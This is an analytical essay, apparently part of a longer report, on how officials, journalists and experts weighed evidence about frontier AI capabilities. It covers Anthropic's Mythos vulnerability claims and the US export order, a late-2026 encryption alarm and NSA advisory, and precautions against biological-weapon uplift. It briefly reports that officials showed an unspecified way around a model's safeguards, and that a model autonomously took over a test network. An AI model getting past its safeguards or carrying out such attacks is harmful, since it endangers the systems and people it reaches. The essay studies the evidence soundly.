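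SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that a later community effort found 18 more flaws in curl, four of medium severity and 14 of low. This weakens the idea that little was left to find. Aisle's tool found several of them, including one that had been there since 2001, so Mythos had missed flaws that another tool could find. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one, so this result doesn't invalidate the reports from Mozilla and others, but it makes it hard to believe that Mythos was far ahead of everything else at finding flaws.

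Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. A proper test would give old and new models the same code and budget. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote each report would then decide whether the flaw is real.

### The export controls of June

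On 12 June the US government took a much more drastic step, against two newer models. Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version for general use. The government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. To be sure of complying, the company shut both off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

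Such an order is a far more drastic step than a meeting, but this one appears to have been prompted by worry about safeguards rather than by what the models could do. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. If that account is right, the order adds almost nothing to the evidence of the models' ability. However, Anthropic was itself subject to the order, and officials may have had evidence they didn't share.

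*Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that the government let some trusted partners regain access on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It would be just as wrong to cite the lifting as proof that the models had been harmless, because neither decision was a measurement of Mythos Preview. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the first easing was granted because appropriate safeguards were in place. The final decision came with negotiated conditions. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it followed a review of national security concerns.

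### Danger as marketing

On the day access returned, Crilly (2026, *Security expert*) reported one expert's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were "pure hype". Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, have complained that being regulated as dangerous has become a form of marketing. Customers find a government restriction more convincing than an advertisement as a sign that a product is powerful. If companies expect that benefit, they have a reason to start evidence loops on purpose.

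The suspicion dates back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, citing possible misuse. It also had supporters from the start in the case of Mythos. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus credited Anthropic with restraint but repeated a friend's remark that nobody could separate real concern from fear used as marketing.

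A commercial motive makes a company's statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. If Anthropic would have called its model dangerous in 90 of 100 cases whether or not it was, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave a reader's belief in the claim unchanged. She would need other evidence, such as a failed test, to believe it less. Whether the model took over the network in AISI's test doesn't depend on what Anthropic hoped to sell.

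Both Anthropic and its critics have mixed motives. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, but it gained publicity and partners who would pay for the model once their credits ran out. In June it lost all sales of its two best models for more than two weeks and objected publicly, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the marketing theory. Among the critics, Hugging Face depends on openly shared models, which strict rules could threaten, and Aisle competes with Mythos. Thomas Vartanian, who runs a financial technology and cybersecurity centre, told Kutler and Weldon that hype is "always present" when a company markets a new technology, but that Mythos seemed to be much more than "a brilliant marketing strategy".

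### Later models and the April claim

The April results no longer show what the best models can do. By June, Mythos 5 was modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. It succeeded 36.7 percent of the time on CyScenarioBench, which requires a complete attack, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic figures that Epoch AI reports. Later that month, OpenAI received clearance for a limited preview of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kutler and Weldon reported. Bailey told Parliament in July that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind, and by October Anthropic was offering approved security professionals another successor, Mythos 5.1. Tests of these later models don't measure what Mythos Preview could do in April.

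The tests partly support Anthropic's claim. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, and it could take over a small, undefended network by itself. Whether it was much better at finding flaws than an older model with the same budget is still unsettled, and the curl result counts against the strongest version of that claim. These conclusions come from the tests and would stand without any of the meetings, warnings or export orders. On their own, those responses show only that many officials were worried and that most of them had heard about the danger, directly or indirectly, from Anthropic.

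## Official warnings: the encryption alarm of late 2026

Most of the financial authorities that reacted to Mythos had only Anthropic's account to go on. In the encryption alarm at the end of the year, two government agencies acted two days apart, one with less information than those authorities had and the other with much more. Observers drew a conclusion from each agency's action. The first, that someone had probably broken RSA-2048, had almost no evidence to support it. The second, that AI companies had found a weakness in a different kind of encryption, came from a close reading of an official document and has held up fairly well so far.

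Three kinds of encryption matter here. RSA, which dates from 1978, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In RSA-2048, that number is 2,048 bits long. Elliptic curve cryptography does the same jobs with much shorter keys, and relies on the difficulty of working out how many times someone has added a point on a curve to itself. A large quantum computer could break both kinds, if anyone managed to build one. Post-quantum encryption uses problems that even such a computer should be unable to solve. The two main American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

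### How the rumour grew

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared drafts of new research on lattices with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Few other people knew. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that Nature ran a story ten days later about a possible breakthrough that could devastate encryption. On Saturday 28 November, The Guardian reported that AI companies were withholding significant findings. That weekend Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, posted a link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which had promised a statement there but not yet published it.

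The link was reasonable evidence that someone had found something, because the group's 21 members, from institutions such as MIT and Stanford, would not have reserved a web page for a statement without a reason. But they would have done the same for many discoveries less extreme than a break of RSA-2048. The link therefore supported the claim that an AI company had an important result in cryptography, but hardly supported the claim that the company had broken RSA-2048. Knodel notes the irony that the experts had formed the group to give measured guidance, and people took its existence as a sign of catastrophe.

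Elon Musk then repeated the RSA rumour, and on Monday 30 November the German agency, the BSI, opened its review. It gave no schedule and named no affected systems, EconoTimes reported. No AI company had made the claim in public, and security experts doubted it, according to The Straits Times. The review therefore had no known basis beyond what Musk had heard. The BSI had good reason to look into the rumour whether or not it was true, because banks that rely on RSA need false alarms denied nearly as much as they need warnings of real threats.

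Tangermann, whose headline turned the review into a warning, added that the BSI had raised its assessment of the threat to IT systems to "tense to critical" earlier in the month. The agency did so before the rumours took off, and the rating covers threats to computer systems in general, though a reader could easily take it as further support for the rumours.

A better clue in the same article was that anonymous sources had told Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is meant to replace RSA. Anyone who checked which kind of encryption each item concerned would have noticed that the best-sourced report of the day was about something other than the rumour.

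### The lattice papers

Anthropic published its papers late that evening. Their main result was a way for a quantum computer to attack the type of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group released its statement the same day, and its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the result was theoretically important but harmless in practice.

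The number of steps in the new attack grows roughly as n to the power of log n, where n is the size of each building block of the lattice. This quasi-polynomial growth is much slower than mathematicians had expected. If the blocks were made ever larger, the new attack would eventually beat the old ones by any margin, but the standards fix n at 256. The exponent also includes a multiplier that depends on the number of blocks. Without it, the exponent would be log₂ 256, or 8, and the attack would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which ordinary computers can handle. With the multiplier included, the group estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, and called this scale "galactic". The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer steps and are still far out of reach. The standards are also strengthened by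 adding blocks rather than enlarging them, so strengthening them wouldn't give the new attack its theoretical advantage.

The group expected improvements to the work soon but didn't know whether they would ever threaten the standards. Otto reports that Anthropic itself had become somewhat less confident that the mathematics would hold up in the long run. The group still advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, because a far smaller quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves.

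The rumour had lacked this kind of evidence. The discovery came from Anthropic alone, but the group's members estimated the cost themselves, with some help from AI models, and other mathematicians could check both the discovery and the estimate because the papers were public. Nothing in the group's assessment suggested that anyone had broken RSA. By Monday night it was reasonable to conclude that the RSA rumour had been a garbled version of the lattice papers. That may be true, but people who knew about a second, secret discovery could also have started the rumour.

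### The warning of 2 December

On Wednesday the NSA (2026) advised everyone who runs or supplies American national security systems to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. One reason it gave was that "Frontier SI companies" had disclosed recent discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. SI stands for super intelligence, the agencies' term for advanced AI.

The advice alone would have been weak evidence of a discovery. New equipment for national security systems had to use quantum-resistant encryption from 1 January, and an executive order earlier in the year had moved the federal deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. An agency with a deadline 30 days away might well publish a stern reminder even if nobody had discovered anything. The sentence about the companies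 is much harder to explain that way. Officials would be unlikely to invent a disclosure that the companies could deny the same afternoon, and Anthropic and OpenAI joined six other technology firms in backing the advice that night.

Otto linked the warning to the lattice papers, which had come out two days before. But the NSA was telling people to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards the papers had called into question, and a weakness in those standards would have been a strange reason to hurry towards them. The companies confirmed on 5 December that the warning and the papers were unrelated.

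Another headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026), then overstated the official position. The NSA had written that the discoveries "impact the security" of some systems, which could mean anything from a slight loss of safety margin to a complete break, and the article acknowledged that no company had announced a break. Unlike the BSI, the NSA had issued a warning, so the headline exaggerated only the warning's content.

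Some readers, such as Knodel, made the opposite mistake. Writing the day after the NSA's warning, she treated the affair mainly as a lesson in resisting hype. She cited the NSA's joint statement with two other US government offices, but only for its news that the administration was speeding up the move to post-quantum encryption. She didn't mention that the same officials had reported new discoveries. Her criticism of the rumours was fair, but the second official action had a different origin from the first and deserved separate judgement.

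The American statements also seemed to contradict each other. Officials wrote in the joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA wrote of "a significant threat" in its own release. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They are easier to reconcile given their different audiences. The NSA was counting the discoveries and future quantum computers together, and it worries about adversaries who record encrypted messages now and decrypt them decades later. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. An attack that is still years from being practical threatens those secrets,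 but not data that matters only for a few years, such as most people's shopping history.

The NSA has a low threshold for acting to protect secrets. It would urge quick action against an attack that most companies could ignore for years, so its urgency is good evidence that a weakness exists, but not that anyone can exploit it soon.

### Valsorda's reading, step by step

Officials hadn't named the affected encryption. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, tried to work it out from the technical advisory that the NSA published with its press release. Within hours he posted his conclusion that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves include P-256 and Curve25519, which protect a large share of internet traffic. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) explains his reasoning.

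1. When the NSA recommends post-quantum encryption it means ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the only general-purpose methods its current rules allow. Officials would not send people there if the discoveries affected lattices, so the weakness must be somewhere else.
2. The NSA mentioned the discoveries "alongside" its existing concerns about quantum computing and reported no progress in building quantum computers. A new attack that needed such a machine would not be a significant threat without that progress. The attack therefore probably runs on ordinary computers.
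3. The NSA told operators to look in particular for methods outside its approved lists. Its examples included every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, which leaves P-256 on the wrong side of the line. They also included EdDSA, a signature method that commonly uses Curve25519, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about 256 bits. RSA was not among the examples.
4. For systems that can't switch to post-quantum signatures yet, the NSA named two acceptable substitutes, P-384 and RSA with keys of about 3,000 bits. It even allowed 2,000-bit RSA in some older systems. It would not have done so if the companies had broken RSA.
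5. The NSA had long opposed hybrid encryption, which combines an older method with a post-quantum one. It now allowed a widely available hybrid. Valsorda took this change of policy as a sign of how much of a hurry the agency was in.

The third step, which Valsorda called the most telling, is weaker than it looks because the lists that the NSA referred to are not new. One of them, CNSA 1.0, dates from 2015 and has never included P-256. An official drafting a routine reminder could have copied the exclusions from it without knowing about any discovery, so their appearance in December 2026 reveals little about what the companies had found. The examples are slightly more informative, because someone had to choose them, and pairing-based cryptography is a specialised technique that isn't an obvious choice for a general reminder.

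The fourth step also follows the 2015 list, which approves both substitutes, but copying is a less convincing explanation here. If the companies had broken RSA, officials would have had to depart from the list to avoid directing the country's most sensitive systems to a broken method. They kept RSA and tolerated keys of the size that the rumour concerned. The advisory is therefore considerably better evidence that RSA-2048 had not been broken than that P-256 had been. The NSA's warning counts against what Musk had heard, although some readers took it as confirmation.

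The second step is open to doubt too. A discovery that reduced the size of quantum computer needed to break a curve would also affect the security of systems in use, and an agency with 75-year secrets would care about it. BagheeraAltered (2026) observes in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that the companies have not revealed whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Still, a better quantum attack would probably threaten P-384 as well, which would make it an odd substitute to recommend.

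The fifth step is good evidence of urgency, because an agency is reluctant to give up a position it has defended for years, but it doesn't help identify the weak method. A hybrid stays secure as long as either half does, so the NSA could have allowed it whichever of the older methods was weak.

Valsorda's argument holds only if the NSA revealed the main secret in a list of examples, even though the companies and the government had agreed on what to keep secret. This is less unlikely than it sounds, because operators can't replace a weak method unless someone tells them which it is, and the NSA may have been content for specialists to infer it from the list.

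### Rival readings and later reports

Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, gave broader advice. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), a running collection of reactions, he wrote that he had attended a briefing and that people should assume "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was affected. His words deserve some weight because he had private information and Valsorda had none. But they may not describe the discovery. RSA and elliptic curves are the two older methods that post-quantum encryption replaces, so someone who wanted the whole internet to move quickly would name both. If Prince meant that RSA was already unsafe, it is hard to see why the NSA would still approve it.

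Bellovin agreed with Valsorda that some elliptic curves no longer seemed strong enough. He took the continued approval of RSA to suggest that AI had made no progress on factoring, or possibly that it had proved factoring to be hard. But on SMBlog he described Valsorda's post as the best analysis he had seen, so their two readings are not independent. Like the engineers who judged the Heron report, he could tell whether the argument was good, but he knew no more than Valsorda about what the companies had found.

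The blogger Andy Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, accepts the elliptic-curve reading but suspects that the NSA already knew about the attack. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list, brought RSA back, and told suppliers who hadn't yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on the switch. It later resisted hybrids that combined elliptic curves with lattices, which would make sense if it knew the curves added little protection. Wang also asks how an agency that had learned of an attack only weeks earlier could be confident that nobody would soon extend it to P-384.

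The NSA gave a different explanation in 2015, saying that progress towards quantum computers had made elliptic curves a poor long-term investment. Bellovin accepts this in a history of the period. Wang replies that no such computer was close in 2015 and that RSA would have been vulnerable to one too. That is odd, but there are more ordinary explanations. RSA was already installed in many places, and an agency that expects to replace everything may see no point in paying for two replacements. The NSA also doesn't have to be sure that P-384 will last, since it is offering P-384 only as a stopgap. Wang's theory fits the facts, but there is little independent evidence for it.

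The 2026 advisory is weaker evidence of a discovery made that year to the extent that it follows from decisions made in 2015. Wang and Valsorda both cite the exclusion of P-256 to support different accounts, but on either account the exclusion can't be a new response to what the AI companies reported.

Other specialists passed on rumours, many of which Tsai quotes. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a "reliable source" that P-256 was broken, and he reminded readers that cryptographers call a system broken if an attack needs much less computation than the designers promised, even if nobody has the computing power to run it. Breaking an elliptic curve with an N-bit key normally takes about 2^(N/2) steps, and the mathematician John D. Cook reported speculation that the rumoured method would reduce that to 2^(N/3).

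| Curve | Steps with the best known attack | Steps with the rumoured attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit curves, such as P-256 | 2¹²⁸ | about 2⁸⁵ |
| P-384 | 2¹⁹² | 2¹²⁸ |

On these figures, the attack on P-256 would take about one seven-trillionth of the computation previously needed, which is still a very large amount, and P-384 would be as strong as everyone had thought P-256 was. That would explain why the NSA rejected P-256 and kept P-384, and why officials saw a threat that was neither immediate nor widespread. But someone who had read the advisory and wanted a theory to match it could have arrived at N/3 without any inside knowledge, so the agreement between the rumour and the advisory may not be a coincidence that needs explaining.

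Sources told Marin Ivezic, who writes about post-quantum security, that "the lab" expected to need at least six months to demonstrate its attack. He had not seen the work himself. If his sources are right, nobody has yet used the method to break a real key, and the discovery is a mathematical result, with only an estimate of the resources needed to use it in practice. His sources, Schneier's and Cook's may be different people, may all have spoken to one person, or in some cases may only have read Valsorda. Outsiders can't tell, so the three accounts can't be counted as separate confirmations.

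The strongest support for the elliptic-curve reading is probably Google's decision to stop trusting some P-256 keys. BagheeraAltered reports that on 15 March 2027 the Chrome browser will stop trusting those held by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Wang noticed that Chrome was rejecting only P-256, although the authorities could have moved to RSA as easily as to P-384. The change forces other organisations to replace working certificates within months, and Google's staff would have had little reason to impose it if P-256 were no weaker than before. Google was among the companies that backed the government's advice on 2 December, so its engineers may have known what the discovery was. But they may have been following the NSA's list, in which case the decision is much weaker evidence.

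### Why one action was evidence and the other was not

The German and American agencies both employ expert cryptographers and acted in the same week on claims about AI and encryption. But their actions differ in almost every way that affects how much an observer can learn from them.

| | BSI, 30 November | NSA, 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | A public rumour | Confidential disclosures by AI companies |
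| What it told people | That experts were reviewing a claim | That discoveries affected some encryption in use |
| What it asked others to do | Nothing | Find particular methods and replace them |
| If the claim were false | It would probably have opened the same review | It might have issued a reminder, but not cited a disclosure |

Specific instructions matter because they can be wrong in ways that others will notice. "We are reviewing the matter" would fit any set of facts. An instruction to stop using P-256 but keep P-384 would be odd if the companies had found a flaw in RSA, so it helps a reader rule out some possibilities. It is also expensive to follow, and officials who ask thousands of organisations to replace equipment will have to answer for it if the reason turns out to be imaginary, whereas a review occupies a few experts for a few days.

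The BSI's finished assessment could still turn out to be valuable, particularly if its cryptographers gain access to the companies' work.

### What the later statements added

Other authorities and companies responded quickly to the American warning. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said on the same day that the warning reinforced the case for moving faster, and asked for "a measured approach". Constantin reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer, told the Financial Times that the discovery was both new and valid. Whitehouse's colleagues had their information from the NSA. His description of the discovery as new is only slight evidence against Wang's theory, since an agency that had kept a weakness secret for eleven years might not mention it in a briefing.

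The statement by the eight technology companies resembled the NSA's press release so closely that Tangermann remarked on the wording. The resemblance isn't surprising, since at least Cloudflare had attended a briefing, and Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied the discoveries. Eight large firms were willing to support the advice in public, which might persuade a hesitant bank to act on it, but their signatures don't show that they had all examined the mathematics.

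On 5 December the two AI companies identified themselves as the source. In a joint statement that Anthropic published, they wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, which rules out a mere programming error. They also confirmed that the government had been referring to these discoveries three days earlier. This was the most useful sentence in the statement for tracing the evidence, because it showed that the NSA's warning, the joint statement by the three US offices, the British comments and the companies' own announcement all led back to the same research, and so counted as one piece of evidence. The companies did not name the affected encryption, so Valsorda's reading still lacked official confirmation.

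Wang's theory is the only known one in which the NSA's warning has a source other than the AI companies' work. If the agency had found the same weakness by 2015, its agreement with the companies would be strong independent confirmation, but nothing made public so far establishes that it did. The NSA may also have checked the companies' work before issuing the warning, since it has the staff and acting without some examination would have been reckless. Such a check would make a mistake in the discovery less likely, but it would not count as an independent discovery.

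Market reactions are even harder to interpret. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, so Valsorda's conclusion had a direct bearing on it and the RSA rumour did not. After the companies' statement on 5 December, Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. The statement did not say whether Bitcoin's mathematics was affected. Traders seem to have been relieved that it denied an "immediate threat", and then to have noticed how much it left out. On 3 December, four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer and more secure types of address, CoinDesk reported in an article that Tsai quotes. The transfers came hours after the NSA's warning and look like a precaution, but the wallets may all belong to one person, and their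 owner or owners could have been nervous without inside information.

### One discovery or two

The companies wrote that their researchers had "separately found" the weaknesses. Both companies may have found the same flaw without any contact, or they may have found different flaws that the statement described together. Or one may have found a flaw first and the other gone looking after hearing, perhaps only through gossip, that there was something to find, though "separately" would then be a generous description. Other accounts don't settle which happened, because the NSA referred to "discoveries", Whitehouse to "a discovery", and Ivezic's sources to a single lab.

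How much this matters depends on the claim, and it matters fairly little to whether the weakness is real. A mathematical attack is much easier to check than to invent, and researchers can try it on a small curve they already know how to break. If either OpenAI or Anthropic had simply repeated the other's work and found that it held up, that would still be good evidence.

Whether the two discoveries were independent matters far more for predicting who else will find the weakness. If two teams reach the same result without a hint from each other, that suggests any team with a similar model could now reach it, and a third discovery, perhaps by someone who won't report it, could come soon. One team's discovery followed by a replication is much weaker evidence, because knowing that an answer exists, and roughly where, makes it much easier to find. The companies were reasoning from independent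 discovery when they warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Ivezic likewise believes that officials expected others to find the same weakness soon and chose to protect industry while they could. Even two separate discoveries would not be fully independent, since the models behind them had probably learned from much the same mathematical literature. But a foreign competitor's model would have learned from it too, so this overlap hardly weakens the warning.

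The companies could fill part of the gap left by their unpublished timelines without helping attackers. In April, Anthropic published hashes of its descriptions of unpatched software flaws. Similar hashes of each company's first written account of the weakness, deposited at the time with someone both companies trusted, would later show who had written what and when. They would not show whether one team had heard that the other had a promising lead, which only the researchers could say.

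## Regulation: from company precautions to official reports and laws

The encryption alarm lasted about a week, but the claim that AI can help novices make biological weapons has circulated among institutions for much longer. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because of it, and experts then described those safeguards in two official reports, one for California and one for an international audience. California also passed a law on the most advanced AI models. Someone who saw only the end of this sequence might think that companies, scientists and lawmakers had each confirmed the danger.

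Researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference AI makes to what a person can do. The claim is that a model gives substantial uplift to people with basic scientific training who want to make a biological weapon, compared with what they could do using the internet alone. This is a stronger claim than saying that AI knows a great deal of biology, which few people now dispute, but a weaker one than saying that an attack is likely.

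### What the companies had established

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections from the company's own safety policy. They include stronger security against theft of the model and filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers. The company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model". Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some relevant tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for the protections.

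Under Anthropic's policy, a model needs the higher standard if it reaches a certain level of ability, or if the company can't yet show that it is far enough below that level. An inconclusive test therefore has the same consequence as a positive one. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Anthropic also decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if nobody had shown that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were needed and to start learning from mistakes. Both reasons would have applied whatever Opus 4 could do, so the decision is weak evidence about the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests cleared Opus 4.

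The precaution also had fairly small drawbacks, so Anthropic needed less evidence to adopt it. The company expected the filters to need only moderate extra computing power and to block few legitimate requests, and it kept Opus 4 on general sale, unlike Mythos Preview a year later.

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was taking "a precautionary approach". Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it thought several small improvements might together have put the new one over it.

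OpenAI's test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on one set of virology questions. It scored higher than any other model on a test of correcting laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42 percent. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Seven invited experts thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They expected beginners to still need practical skills and judgement, and found mistakes that could set back even semi-experienced users by months.

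These results are the evidence, and the "High" label is OpenAI's response to them, so someone who has read the results shouldn't count the label as further evidence. The same goes for GPT-5, which OpenAI labelled "High" soon afterwards with the same caveat in almost the same words.

The label also depends on management. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that OpenAI's chief executive can approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations. Leaving the label off would therefore not have been strong evidence that the model was safe.

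### Why "could not rule out" differs from "found"

In this invented example, a company puts safeguards on every model that its tests don't clear. The two middle columns give the number of cases out of 100 in which each thing would happen. The last column gives the probability that a reader should assign to substantial uplift if she starts at 10 percent.

| What the reader learns | If the model gives substantial uplift | If it doesn't | Her new probability |
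|---|---|---|---|
| The tests found the ability | 30 | 1 | 77% |
| The tests were inconclusive | 66 | 59 | 11% |
| The tests cleared the model | 4 | 40 | 1% |
| The company added safeguards, for a reason it hasn't given | 96 | 60 | 15% |

A reader who knows only about the safeguards should raise her estimate that the model has the ability from 10 to 15 percent, since a positive test might be the reason for them. If the company then explains that its tests were inconclusive, she should lower it to 11 percent, because this rules out the most alarming explanation. If a journalist leaves out that caveat and writes that the company found the ability, the reader's estimate would rise to 77 percent.

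Real test results don't fall neatly into three groups. An inconclusive result just below the threshold is more worrying than one far below it, and both companies reported that their models were improving. The true likelihood ratio for "could not rule out" was therefore probably higher than in the example, though still far below the ratio for "found".

Some journalists kept the caveat, but others dropped it. NBC DFW reported that Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold. A Fortune headline credited ChatGPT agent with "the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". In the article, however, Nolan (2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak as saying the company couldn't be sure of this. Barak had also called the risk "very real", so the stronger message came partly from OpenAI's staff. The headline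 of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) left out the "might" in the article's first sentence.

People can approve of a precaution without treating it as a finding that the risk exists. The security organisation NTI, for example, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for using the "High" label "even without definitive evidence of risk".

### How two official reports used the precautions

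Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked for expert advice on AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published about a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3. They wrote that evidence that AI contributes to the risk of novices making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons "has grown", and supported this mostly with material from AI companies.

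| Evidence the California authors listed | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| OpenAI rated its risk levels "Medium" in February 2025 | A company's judgement |
| Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 | A forecast |
| Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | A precaution |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning | A test result, but about cyberattacks |
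| OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists | A test result |
| OpenAI expected its models to cross the "High" threshold soon | A forecast based on its own tests |
| Claude Opus 4 helped users find biological knowledge with harmful uses | A test result |

Here an official list of evidence for a danger does include a precaution taken because of that danger. It also includes Anthropic's forecast, although Anthropic produced both the forecast and the safeguards while watching one series of models improve. A reader who counted every row as separate evidence would count some of the same tests two or three times.

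This is a mild case, though, because even without the precaution and the forecasts, the results for o3 and Opus 4 would support the statement that evidence had grown. Elsewhere Bommasani and colleagues called the evidence on such risks inconclusive. They also tried to pass on Anthropic's caveat but garbled it, writing that the company "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", which means that the safeguards might have been unnecessary. Anthropic had written that it couldn't rule out the need for them. Both statements were true, since the tests were inconclusive, but only Anthropic's explains why it acted.

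The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) separates precautions from evidence more clearly. It describes the safeguards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in a separate box and repeats that the companies lacked definitive evidence. It relies on benchmarks and uplift studies to assess what models can do, and it calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. One study by Anthropic found that AI gave people substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but they used small groups and older models. More realistic tests are difficult to run because a study of actual weapons could break national laws or international treaties.

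The two official reports are not independent of each other. The California report builds directly on the first international edition, from January 2025, and Bengio reviewed a draft of it. Bommasani and Singer, who worked on the California report, then helped write the second international edition. Both teams cite the result that o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists, which comes from one test that SecureBio helped develop. SecureBio also examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI and advised Anthropic on which threats to guard against. If SecureBio has misjudged which laboratory skills matter, the mistake could affect much of this evidence.

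Anthropic's paper on ASL-3 quotes the first International AI Safety Report's statement that AI was lowering some barriers to weapons development. The second edition of the report then describes the ASL-3 safeguards, but cites them as precautions. If it had cited them as proof that the barriers had fallen, the two documents would have been using each other as evidence for the same claim.

### Whether California's law completes the circle

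SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended much the same measures three months earlier, although they took no position on any particular bill. Given the resemblance, their work probably influenced the law's design.

But it doesn't show that lawmakers treated Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards as evidence of danger. Lawmakers can adopt a recommendation on transparency without relying on a passage about weapons, and the recommendation makes sense even if the danger is uncertain. The reasoning from precaution to report to law would be circular, as suspected, only if the bill's findings or a committee's analysis cited the safeguards, or the California report's list that includes them, as a reason to believe that AI helps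 novices. The same test applies to later bills, and a general reference to an expert report wouldn't be enough.

A law prompted by company precautions and official reports would add little evidence about uplift, even if it were later cited as proof. Legislators vote for a bill for many reasons, including its cost, their voters' wishes and the concessions they won from its opponents. They don't normally test models, so their votes would be evidence of uplift only if they had private information about it.

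### What controlled studies found

The largest public laboratory trial began in June 2025, after Anthropic activated ASL-3. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

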